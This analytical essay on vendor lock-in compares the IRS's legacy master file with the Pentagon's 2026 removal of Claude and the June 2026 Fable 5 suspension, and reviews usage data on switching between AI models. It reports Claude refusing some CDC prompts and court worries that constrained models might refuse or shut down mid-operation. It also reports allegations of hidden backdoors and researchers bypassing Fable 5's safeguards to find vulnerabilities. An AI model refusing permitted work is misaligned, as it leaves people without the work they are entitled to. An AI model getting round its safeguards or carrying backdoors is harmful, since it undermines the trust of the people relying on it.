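Unsteady funding and changing priorities explain part of the delay. Congress gave the modernisation programme $406 million in fiscal 2002, $110 million in 2018 and nothing in 2023 or 2024, when the 2022 law supplied the money instead. GAO's *Information Technology* report of January 2023 says the IRS suspended the two essential projects to move resources to higher priorities. The IRS had a large backlog of paper returns at the time and moved $400 million of modernisation money to taxpayer services to help clear it.

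Bloomberg Government's *Chronic IRS Underfunding Makes Modernization Nearly Impossible* argues that such diversions are inevitable when an agency cannot cover its payroll and maintenance. In fiscal 2022 the IRS spent $2.4 billion on operating and maintaining its technology and $0.9 billion on developing it. The funding problem is partly a result of lock-in, because the IRS must first pay to keep the old system working every night and can spend only what is left on its replacement.

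But more money would not have been enough. Congress withdrew over half of what the 2022 law gave the IRS but left intact the $4.8 billion for modernising business systems. In fiscal 2024 the agency planned to spend $338 million on modernising the file but spent $267 million, partly because of contract changes and unused labour.

Another IRS project suggests that the agency would be slow to replace even a less central system. In 2015 it set out to merge more than 60 case management systems into one, and by September 2024 it had spent $634 million on this. A year later, TIGTA's *Although Enterprise Case Management Modernization Has Begun, No Legacy Systems Have Been Decommissioned* (2025) reported that none of the old systems had been shut down, though the IRS plan now lists one retired tool, Entellitrak, among the achievements of fiscal 2025. These systems hold case files that matter to particular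 teams, whereas the whole agency uses the master file. Some of the master file's long life is therefore probably due to how the IRS runs large projects, and the years of delay overstate how deeply the software itself is embedded in the agency.

### Who gained leverage

The IRS depends on the old file, which has no aims and cannot bargain. In Emerson's terms, that dependence should give power to the people who can read the old code and to the contractors who build the new engine. There are signs that the IRS has come to depend on one of those contractors. In June 2025, a month before the new engine was due to go live, an IRS employee told reporters that it could be hard to maintain because the contract of a central vendor that helped build it was ending (Government Executive, 2025).

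The maintainers had less leverage. The IRS lost about 40% of its technology workforce and 80% of its technology leaders in 2025, according to its chief information officer, as reported in Federal News Network's *Trump’s 2027 budget request doubles down on agency reorganizations panned by Congress* (2026). In March 2025 it placed 48 senior technology employees on leave, including 27 who were key managers or had been recruited for their expertise in restructuring, according to TIGTA's *Progress of Information Technology Modernization Efforts for Calendar Year 2024* (2025). The agency needed its specialists as a group, but that did not protect individuals from managers willing to risk losing them. Dependence gives people power only if they can credibly threaten to withhold what the other side needs, and employees who are being pushed out have little to withhold.

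The file may also affect Congress. The IRS expects modernisation to let it carry out changes in tax law faster and more often, which implies that the present system slows them down. Nobody designed the file to affect what legislators can do in a given year, and no one in particular profits when it does.

### A standard for AI services

The IRS decided to replace the Individual Master File more than twenty years ago and has spent billions of dollars, but still runs on it. The system can be replaced in principle, since Java has already replaced its most complex programs. An AI service is irremovable in the same sense only if its owner or customer has seriously tried to stop using it, with enough money and time, and still cannot manage without it. A service that takes a few months to replace does not meet that standard, even if the migration is unpleasant.

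The tax case also suggests that a service is harder to replace when others need its exact behaviour, not just a good result. A person reading a letter drafted by a chatbot will rarely care which model wrote it. AI models often word the same answer differently each time, so software built on them usually has to tolerate some variation, which should make the models easier to replace than the tax file. That advantage could disappear if, for example, a benefits office let a model decide borderline claims for ten years and never wrote down the criteria. Its staff would then have to test any new model against the old one's decisions, much as the IRS tested Java against assembly code, and they might not know which of the old decisions were mistakes.

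The IRS has one advantage over most customers of AI companies. It could postpone its switch because the old file would keep running as long as the agency had the machines and programmers to run it. A customer that rents an AI model lacks this fallback unless it holds its own copy, since the provider can withdraw the model before a replacement is ready.

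## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense decided to stop using Claude, the AI model of the American company Anthropic. Anthropic could not alter or shut down the copies on the department's classified networks, so the department could fall back on them. Removal still took about seven months, roughly five weeks longer than the department had allowed. The two sides went to court over the decision, so sworn statements and internal emails document much of what happened.

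### How Claude reached the classified networks

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 through a partnership between Anthropic, the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. Claude was the first frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) on the government's classified networks, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026). The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the department. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million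 to build AI into the department's work.

In early 2026 the military could use OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok only on unclassified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. Claude was therefore the only language model it could use for classified material.

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It worked on top of existing software, turning masses of intelligence into readable summaries, and was not connected to weapons.

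### What people had built around it

Claude was hard to remove largely because other companies' software depended on it. Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source said Palantir would have to put another model into Maven and rebuild parts of the software, according to a March 2026 Reuters report carried by Air Force Times.

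A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to take one model out and install another. Adapting the prompts and programs built around the model was harder. Suppose a prompt asks Claude to list ship sightings in a table, and a second program reads the table and puts the sightings on a map. If a new model writes a sentence of introduction above the table, the map could stop updating. Somebody has to find each such problem, rewrite the prompt and test the result.

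Pentagon staff had also built their own agents to sift through large amounts of data, and they expected to lose these when they moved to another company's product. They had learned from experience which of Claude's answers needed checking. Kahn worried that in the first months people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

Any replacement also needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office in the Pentagon takes months. The approval requirement makes switching slower and also protects whichever company gets approved first, since customers can't try a rival until it is approved too. This was probably the strongest source of lock-in at the start, because nobody could move classified work to a model that wasn't yet on the network.

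Several groups had wanted Claude to spread through the department. The Pentagon paid for it, and its IT staff worked to get military users comfortable with AI. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations with Anthropic, said that Claude had become "deeply embedded" while other AI companies had made less effort to win such customers. He mentioned forward-deployed engineers, who are a supplier's staff working inside a customer's organisation. Anthropic therefore sought its position in the ordinary commercial sense. But nobody seems to have set out to make the Pentagon depend on a single model, and its leaders were surprised to find that it did.

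### From a contract dispute to a ban

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

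The argument became more urgent after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. According to Pentagon officials, an Anthropic executive then asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied having discussed specific operations with partners beyond routine technical matters, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Michael still took the question as a warning. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports his account of the reaction on a podcast. Michael imagined the software failing or refusing a request during the next such operation, and he told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He said it was a "whoa moment" for the whole leadership to see that they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

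Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and told him the Pentagon had many other vendors. But around the same time, a senior administration official conceded to Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

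Anthropic refused. In a post on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, writing "We don't need it, we don't want it", but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a deadline that fell on 1 September.

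### Removal and resistance

Civilian agencies began removing Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and Treasury staff had lost access by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Most civilian agencies could get the government version of Claude only after an agreement in August 2025, which gave them about six months to build anything on it. The Pentagon had used that version since March 2025 and had built it into software that other work relied on, which probably explains most of the difference in speed.

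The order met quiet resistance inside the Pentagon, according to officials, staff and contractors who spoke to Reuters. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to move fully to a rival or to stop using Claude in a way that would let them return to it quickly. Those who complied often did so reluctantly, and one official said staff were obeying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

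Some of them thought Claude was simply better. One IT contractor said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Others were defending their own work, and developers would probably have been just as attached to another company's product if they had built their agents on it. Delaying also made financial sense for anyone who expected a settlement. If moving a system costs $1 million and there is an even chance that the order will lapse, waiting cuts the expected cost to $500,000, as long as there is still time to move later. There was some reason to expect a settlement. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here".

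The quality of some work fell. Staff who had used Claude to search large datasets went back to doing it by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel. One senior official said software developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code, but added that they should not rely on a single tool. These accounts come from anonymous sources in the first weeks, when the disruption was likely to be worst. Nobody has measured how much work slowed overall.

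The military kept using Claude in its war with Iran. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to another model, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that on 8 June the department was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models for its classified systems.

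On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

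Michael's account of Maven is hard to check. The department was still testing replacements for its classified systems in June, so Maven either switched during the summer or switched before the other systems. Michael also had a reason to present the transition as a success, and he told reporters it had "been great". If he was right, Maven stopped depending on Claude well before October, and the seven months are best read as the time until the last use ended.

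### Forecasts and outcome

Several people close to the work predicted how long parts of it would take.

| Who | When | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security | March | 12 to 18 months to certify a system that replaces an existing one | Claude was out after about seven months |
| Pentagon chief information officer | 5 March | Removal within 180 days | About five weeks late |
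| Cameron Stanley | 17 March | More than a month before the transition could start | Testing of replacements continued in June |
| Emil Michael | 10 September | Finished by the end of the month | The Pentagon confirmed the end on 5 October |

Saunders's forecast was the least accurate, although he had helped the military adopt AI chatbots. He was describing what certification normally takes, but the president had ordered this removal, and the replacements came from companies that already worked with the Pentagon on unclassified networks. Palantir also kept the rest of Maven and changed the model inside it, which is a smaller job than certifying a new platform.

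The comparison still makes the Pentagon look slightly better than it should, because Saunders's estimate was for putting an approved substitute in place, while the October announcement was about ending the use of Claude. A task that has gone back to Excel counts toward ending the use of Claude but not toward replacing it. The number of old workflows with working replacements is not public, so his estimate could still prove right for some of them.

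Delay had made the US tax agency's old file harder to replace, but it helped the Pentagon because rival AI models were improving every month. Before the ban, an official had said they were behind. By September, according to Michael, Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael is not a neutral judge, but it is plausible that the rival models had improved.

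Claude was easier to remove than the tax file. The Pentagon missed its own deadline by a few weeks but got the model out during a war. Security approval and classified networks made this a harder case than most. Ordinary firms need no such approval, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 tested their ability to switch. But few firms could order their suppliers to cooperate or absorb the cost as easily as the Pentagon could.

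### The remedy of several models

Michael also blamed the Pentagon for its position, saying in September that it had been a mistake, whatever the dispute, for the department to be "solely reliant on one model". He gave the example of a supplier that falls behind its competitors and leaves soldiers with a worse tool. A copy of a model that nobody can switch off does not protect against that, because Anthropic cannot update a deployed model and must train a new one to replace it. The Pentagon therefore depended partly on models that Anthropic had not yet made.

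The Pentagon's remedy was multi-homing, or using several suppliers at once. "I just I want all of them," Michael had said in March, adding that he wanted to give every company the same terms because he needed redundancy. In Emerson's scheme, developing other sources in this way directly reduces each supplier's power. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and xAI also joined.

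Having several suppliers protects a customer when one raises its price or falls behind, because work can move to another, but not when they all refuse the same request. According to Scientific American, OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, but after a backlash from staff and the public it added surveillance safeguards much like those Anthropic had wanted. The Pentagon therefore still faced some limits set by an AI company after changing suppliers.

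The Pentagon did not become less reliant on AI either. One official at a September defence conference said he would not discuss a piece of work with his team until it had been through AI at least once, partly to force them to learn the skill. Another complained that AI on government systems lagged far behind what he could use at home, where he paid for Claude himself and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours at work. He attributed the gap to the limits of GenAI.mil, which could not run his own agents or connect to his inbox, so it is weak evidence of what the Pentagon lost by removing Claude. But his complaint shows that at least some officials wanted more AI after the removal. The Pentagon had ended its lock-in to one provider while becoming more committed to working with AI.

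### Whether Anthropic could influence its own model

Michael set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo of 2 March. He argued that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model could contain hidden "backdoors", and that its performance could drift as Anthropic introduced new data. The Pentagon had used two laws to exclude the company, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite conclusions.

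In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government had not rebutted evidence that Anthropic could not access a model once it was deployed. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it had no technical means of enforcing its contractual ban on certain uses. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version themselves before it went into use. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still claimed that it could not trust Anthropic, but Lin found that its real motive had been to punish the company for criticising the government, in violation of the First Amendment.

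The federal appeals court in Washington decided the other case two to one on 25 September. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that Anthropic's safety restrictions could compromise military operations. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, pointed to the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. It considered weighing the risks of a new technology to be the Secretary's responsibility and found that he had stayed within his powers.

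This is consistent with the finding that Anthropic couldn't change a deployed model, because a provider can shape a model before delivering it. Training determines which requests a model will refuse, and the model will still refuse them on a network the provider cannot reach. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Nobody accused Anthropic of malice then, but the episode shows how a provider's caution can hinder a customer's work without the provider intervening remotely.

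But this reasoning applies to every AI company, because all of them train their models and none can promise that a model will never refuse. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas said at the May hearing that the government was still concerned "that the model is still unpredictable". To single out Anthropic, the Pentagon needed a reason to think that this company in particular would build in harmful limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government, offered one in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), arguing that a supplier of mission-critical AI that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain whether the tool will work. This is a fair reason to choose another supplier but a weaker one to treat the company as a potential saboteur, particularly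 when Michael was still trying to sign a contract with it the day after the designation.

### Who gained leverage

For a few weeks in early 2026, Anthropic had leverage over the Pentagon. The Pentagon had no model other than Claude on its classified networks, so Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms without immediately losing the work. Claude's only part in the dispute was being useful. Anthropic used its leverage to defend two limits. It did not win them, but avoiding them took the Pentagon seven months and required it to rebuild software.

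The government had more leverage, and it came from outside the contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, because companies that wanted military work had reason to avoid Anthropic. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need to choose its AI suppliers in wartime.

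Anthropic kept some influence because it had something the government wanted. In April it announced Mythos, a model it planned to deploy for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed senior officials on it. According to news reports that Judge Lin cited in her ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos that same month. At the time, the rest of the department was under orders to remove Claude.

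On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). A week later 17 former national security officials from both parties backed the request. They pointed out that no other court can hear challenges under this law, so the ruling governs how the Pentagon may treat every defence contractor. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

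A win for Anthropic would not by itself bring Claude back to the Pentagon. Even Judge Lin, who found the ban illegal, wrote that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier.

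## Switching between AI models: the June 2026 suspension and the market evidence

The Pentagon had months to stop using Claude, but Anthropic's commercial customers lost its newest model, Claude Fable 5, in one evening. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June 2026, three days after the model went on sale, Anthropic received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals from using it, including the company's own foreign employees. The directive also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that a small number of cybersecurity partners were using. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

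### What broke and what came back

The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including competitors', could find the same ones. Anthropic had shut out Americans too because it could not reliably check users' nationality as they worked, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Access returned the next day on Anthropic's own services, but customers who bought the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer.

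The suspension probably caused little disruption, because few customers had had time to build on Fable 5. Forrester, a research firm, reached the same judgement, according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an online study of the suspension. Customers who had started using the model could return to what they had used the week before, which for many was another Claude model. The episode therefore tested lock-in to a single new model. A directive covering every Claude model would have tested lock-in to the provider, and would have been much more disruptive for firms that had spent a year fitting their software to Claude.

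The service returned with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. It did so in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July and had to pay for it separately after that.

### Where the work went

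The most detailed usage figures come from OpenRouter, a gateway through which software developers reach hundreds of models from many companies. It publishes the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each model handles. *Quantitative Analysis* added these up by company for the four weeks around the suspension.

| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
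|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

The Chinese company Z.ai released a model called GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Anyone may download and run it, and its price was about a tenth of Fable 5's. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the 3.1 percentage points that Anthropic lost after its peak.

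The figures support a milder conclusion. Anthropic's share peaked in the week it launched Fable 5 but had been 19.1% the week before, so the suspension left it only 1.5 points below where it started. Total traffic on OpenRouter grew by a third during June, and Anthropic's models handled about 4.6 trillion tokens in the first of these weeks and 5.6 trillion in the last, so they had more traffic after the suspension than before Fable 5 launched. DeepSeek and Google lost more share than Anthropic did, although nobody had suspended their models. GLM-5.2 would also have gained some users anyway, since it was new and cheap. Z.ai already had some traffic too. In the study's own daily figures, its older model GLM-5.1 handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of the total.

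Those daily figures do show how fast work can move on a gateway. Traffic to GLM-5.1 jumped to 345 billion tokens on 17 June, as interest in its successor rose, and fell back to 67 billion two days later, once developers could use GLM-5.2. It is unclear whether people switched by hand or their software switched for them. Poe Zhao, an analyst Reuters interviewed, expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers would send some tasks to GLM and keep the rest where they were.

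Ordinary businesses barely changed AI providers. Ramp, a payment card and expense software company, uses its clients' spending to estimate what share of American businesses pay for each AI company's products. The share paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June to 42.4%, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, while OpenAI's stayed almost flat at 39.5%. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that Anthropic's share had reached 43.5% by July.

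The suspension affected how much customers spent more than how many customers there were. The Financial Times story *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the suspension, and then recovered. The software developer Simon Willison, who summarised the story, adds that Anthropic expected a third-quarter profit by the same measure it had used to call the second quarter profitable. Card payments followed a similar pattern. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, which the payments company Slash based on its own transactions, shows Anthropic retaking the lead from OpenAI.

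Customers kept paying Anthropic, but relatively few adopted Fable 5. In the month after its return, it made up 6% of the tokens that Ramp's clients bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there, so it cost them about twice as much per token as the company's other models. Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) reports that its share of spending was still about 11% in late August. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, blames the price, which was double that of OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, a rule with "real costs for us with customers", according to the company's statement, reprinted in Davison's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026). The interruption may have put some firms off too, but the availability of cheaper models that did nearly as well is enough to explain most of the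 low adoption. Opus 5, which Anthropic released in late July at a lower price, soon overtook Fable 5 in business spending.

The episode gave the government leverage, or at least showed that it had some. The government had made an American company withdraw a product worldwide within hours. It had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. A firm that pays both companies can switch if one raises its prices, but both companies are subject to the same government. A model downloaded to the firm's own machines gives better protection against such an order, since nobody can switch it off remotely.

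### How many firms use several models

Commentators often cite a survey finding that 81% of large companies now run three or more families of AI models, up from 68%. One example is a chart in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026), an opinion piece by an entrepreneur. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) surveyed 100 senior executives at very large companies, as described in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026). A contractor picked the executives from its own database, not at random, and a16z acknowledges that they may be further ahead with AI than most. The venture firm also discloses that it is an investor in OpenAI.

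The 81% counts companies that use three families "in testing or production", whereas Messer's chart describes them as running three. A model that two engineers are trying out counts the same as one that answers customers. The rise is also uncertain, because at 13 points it only just exceeds the margin of error, which would be about 12 points for the difference between two random samples of 100.

A company that uses three AI models may have no backup for any of them. The previous a16z survey, *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), found that companies bought from several providers partly to avoid lock-in, but mainly because different models were good at different things. Suppose a firm uses Claude to write code, ChatGPT to answer customers and Gemini to search documents. If Claude becomes unavailable, the programmers are stuck until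 someone adapts another model to their work. The firm is better placed than one that has only dealt with Anthropic, because it already has contracts and security clearance with two other suppliers, but it still depends on one provider for each task.

Okta, which manages staff log-ins, examined sign-on records from more than 20,000 organisations and found that most of its business customers were using more than one AI platform in June 2026. The proportion using only one had fallen by 1.2 percentage points in a month. Okta's log-in service works across suppliers, so the company benefits from the idea that firms want several. It also counts office software, meeting transcription and design tools as AI platforms, so some of these firms may be using products that can't replace each other.

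Ramp's June letter reports that only 5.8% of businesses that spend money on AI pay for model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models, including Chinese and freely downloadable ones. Of these businesses, 93.2% also pay Anthropic and 85.8% pay OpenAI. Since 96.4% pay at least one of the two, more than 82% pay both. They spend a median of $248 per employee a month on AI, compared with $10.59 for the median business. The firms with the most alternatives are therefore the heaviest users, and they have added cheaper models without dropping the expensive ones.

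Prices are another sign of how free customers are to leave. Kharazian wrote in the same letter that the big American companies had not made the broad price cuts he would expect if they were losing business. Within about two months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced cuts. The price businesses actually paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Some of that fall may come from customers choosing cheaper models, which is also a form of switching.

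### Gateways and the setting that changes a model

A program that uses an AI model normally sends its requests straight to the provider, in the provider's chosen format. If it uses a gateway instead, it sends every request to one address, in one format that includes the model's name. The gateway forwards the request to the right company and returns the answer. To change models, a developer edits the name. The developer can also list a second model for the gateway to use when the first is unavailable, as *Demand for LLMs* (2025), a study of OpenRouter's data, describes. In June 2026, a program that listed Fable 5 first and Opus 4.8 second would have kept running through the suspension without anyone changing it.

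OpenRouter's traffic grew from over 250 billion tokens a day in April 2025 to about 4.6 trillion a day in late June 2026. Yet most applications on the gateway use one model at a time, even though setting up a spare takes almost no effort. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper that draws on OpenRouter's records, found that only 35.8% of applications had used two or more models in the latest month.

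The same paper measured how long the ten most-used models, and the ten most-used model makers, stay in the top ten.

| Time elapsed | Models still in the top ten | Makers still in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 58.0% | 78.0% |
| 8 weeks | 36.7% | 73.3% |
| 12 weeks | 35.0% | 85.0% |

These shares are measured by tokens, and the shares by money spent are similar after twelve weeks. About two thirds of the leading models drop out within three months, while most of the companies remain. Lock-in to one model is evidently weak among these users, but it is harder to say whether they are locked in to the companies. Someone who moves from one Claude model to the next may find Anthropic's products hard to leave, or may think Anthropic still makes the best model for their needs.

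Individual users behave in much the same way. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and a16z, found that most people who try a model soon stop using it. A few groups stay for a long time, usually people who adopted a model early. The study attributes this to the model being the first to do a task they had been unable to automate, and compares the fit to Cinderella's slipper. But early adopters have also had the longest to build their work around the model, so some may stay because switching would take too much work. The users who left DeepSeek's models and came back a few months later are stronger evidence, because they probably would not have moved twice if switching were difficult.

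OpenRouter makes its money from developers who want a choice of models and have chosen a tool that makes switching easy. A bank whose software connects directly to one provider will switch models far more slowly. OpenRouter can also become a dependency itself, because a program that reaches every model through one company stops working when that company's service goes down.

### What does not move with the setting

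Changing the model's name does not adapt the work people have fitted to the old model, most commonly prompts, the written instructions that tell a model what to do. One executive in a16z's 2025 survey said that "all the prompts have been tuned for OpenAI", that they ran to many pages, and that changing models could take a lot of engineering time. A year earlier, most of the companies surveyed were designing their applications so that one model could easily replace another.

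Wang and colleagues attribute the change to agents, which carry out a job in many steps, each depending on the one before. A small loss of reliability at each step becomes a large one over the whole job. For example, an agent that handles insurance claims in ten steps and gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 90% of claims without error. If a new model gets each step right only 97% of the time because the prompts suit it less well, the agent completes about 74% without error, and faulty claims nearly triple. The new model might do better than the old one with prompts written for it, but somebody has to write them and retest all ten steps.

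The tests matter as much as the prompts. A company that has kept 500 past claims with the correct decisions can test a new model in an afternoon, while one that has relied on its staff's sense that the old model works must build that evidence before it can switch. This may explain why old models stay in use. In the 2026 survey, many firms still used OpenAI's earlier models, often because they had adopted them early and the models continued to "work well enough".

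Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a customer's own examples, ties the customer more tightly because it produces a changed copy of one particular model. The customer can take the examples to another company but has to pay for the training again. According to the 2025 survey, firms were fine-tuning less because newer models did nearly as well with the relevant material in the prompt, which is easier to move elsewhere.

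Some obstacles to switching have little to do with the model. Stored memory of past conversations may stay with the old provider. A new supplier may need security approval, which was the Pentagon's main difficulty. Large firms also often prefer suppliers they already use. In a16z's 2026 survey, 65% preferred an established supplier's AI product where one existed, citing trust, integration with their systems and simpler purchasing. Forrester's *2026 H1 Enterprise Software Earnings Reveal A New Vendor Power Play* argues that switching costs are shifting from databases to the permissions, configurations and agent behaviour that firms build up around their software, in which case a firm could export all its data and still be unable to work right away.

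### The comparison with cloud computing

Cloud computing is an example of where this could lead. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025 and found that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of British spending on basic cloud infrastructure. The CMA blamed the lack of switching on the fees that providers charge for moving data out and the technical differences that force customers to rework their software. It also objected to Microsoft's licensing terms, which make some Microsoft programs more expensive to run on rivals' clouds.

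A cloud provider stores the customer's data, which the customer has to move in order to switch. At a fee of 7 cents a gigabyte, taking out 100 terabytes would cost $7,000, not counting the work of rewriting code. A simple request to an AI model includes the data it needs, and a million tokens of English text is only about four megabytes. Once the model has answered, the customer can send the next request to another provider. This is probably the main reason that the top ten models change every few weeks while few customers leave their cloud, although these are different measurements.

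An AI service becomes much more like a cloud service when it stores a firm's documents, remembers its staff's conversations and runs its agents overnight. Some firms already buy models through their cloud provider and would face the costs of switching both if they left. That tie may be loosening, since about 80% of the firms in a16z's 2026 survey were comfortable buying directly from AI companies, up from about 40% in March 2024.

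### Agents that do the moving

AI may also reduce switching costs, because coding agents can rewrite a program for a new supplier's system, convert files and adjust prompts until a different model gives acceptable answers. The firm in the earlier example plans three years ahead and stays with its provider because moving would cost £50,000 and save only £10,000 a year. If agents cut the cost of moving to £10,000, the firm would recover the money in one year and leave. The most its provider could overcharge without losing the firm would fall from about £16,700 a year to about £3,300.

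Some indirect evidence suggests that AI is making companies more willing to switch software vendors. Futurum Group's *The Hidden Moat*, an analyst firm's interpretation of survey data from February 2026, finds that AI more often prompts companies to extend or consolidate the software they have, or to switch vendors, than to replace bought software with their own programs, which it seldom does.

Messer expects AI companies to find new ways to keep customers as their models become interchangeable. He compares them to the database company Oracle. Databases from different suppliers share a standard language, SQL, but Oracle added its own, PL/SQL, which was faster and could do more. Over decades, its customers wrote their business rules in PL/SQL, and to leave they had to rewrite all of that code. Messer thinks the equivalent today is the "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools,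 instructions and memory. He advises companies to rent models but own the harness. He has businesses in this field that stand to benefit from this advice.

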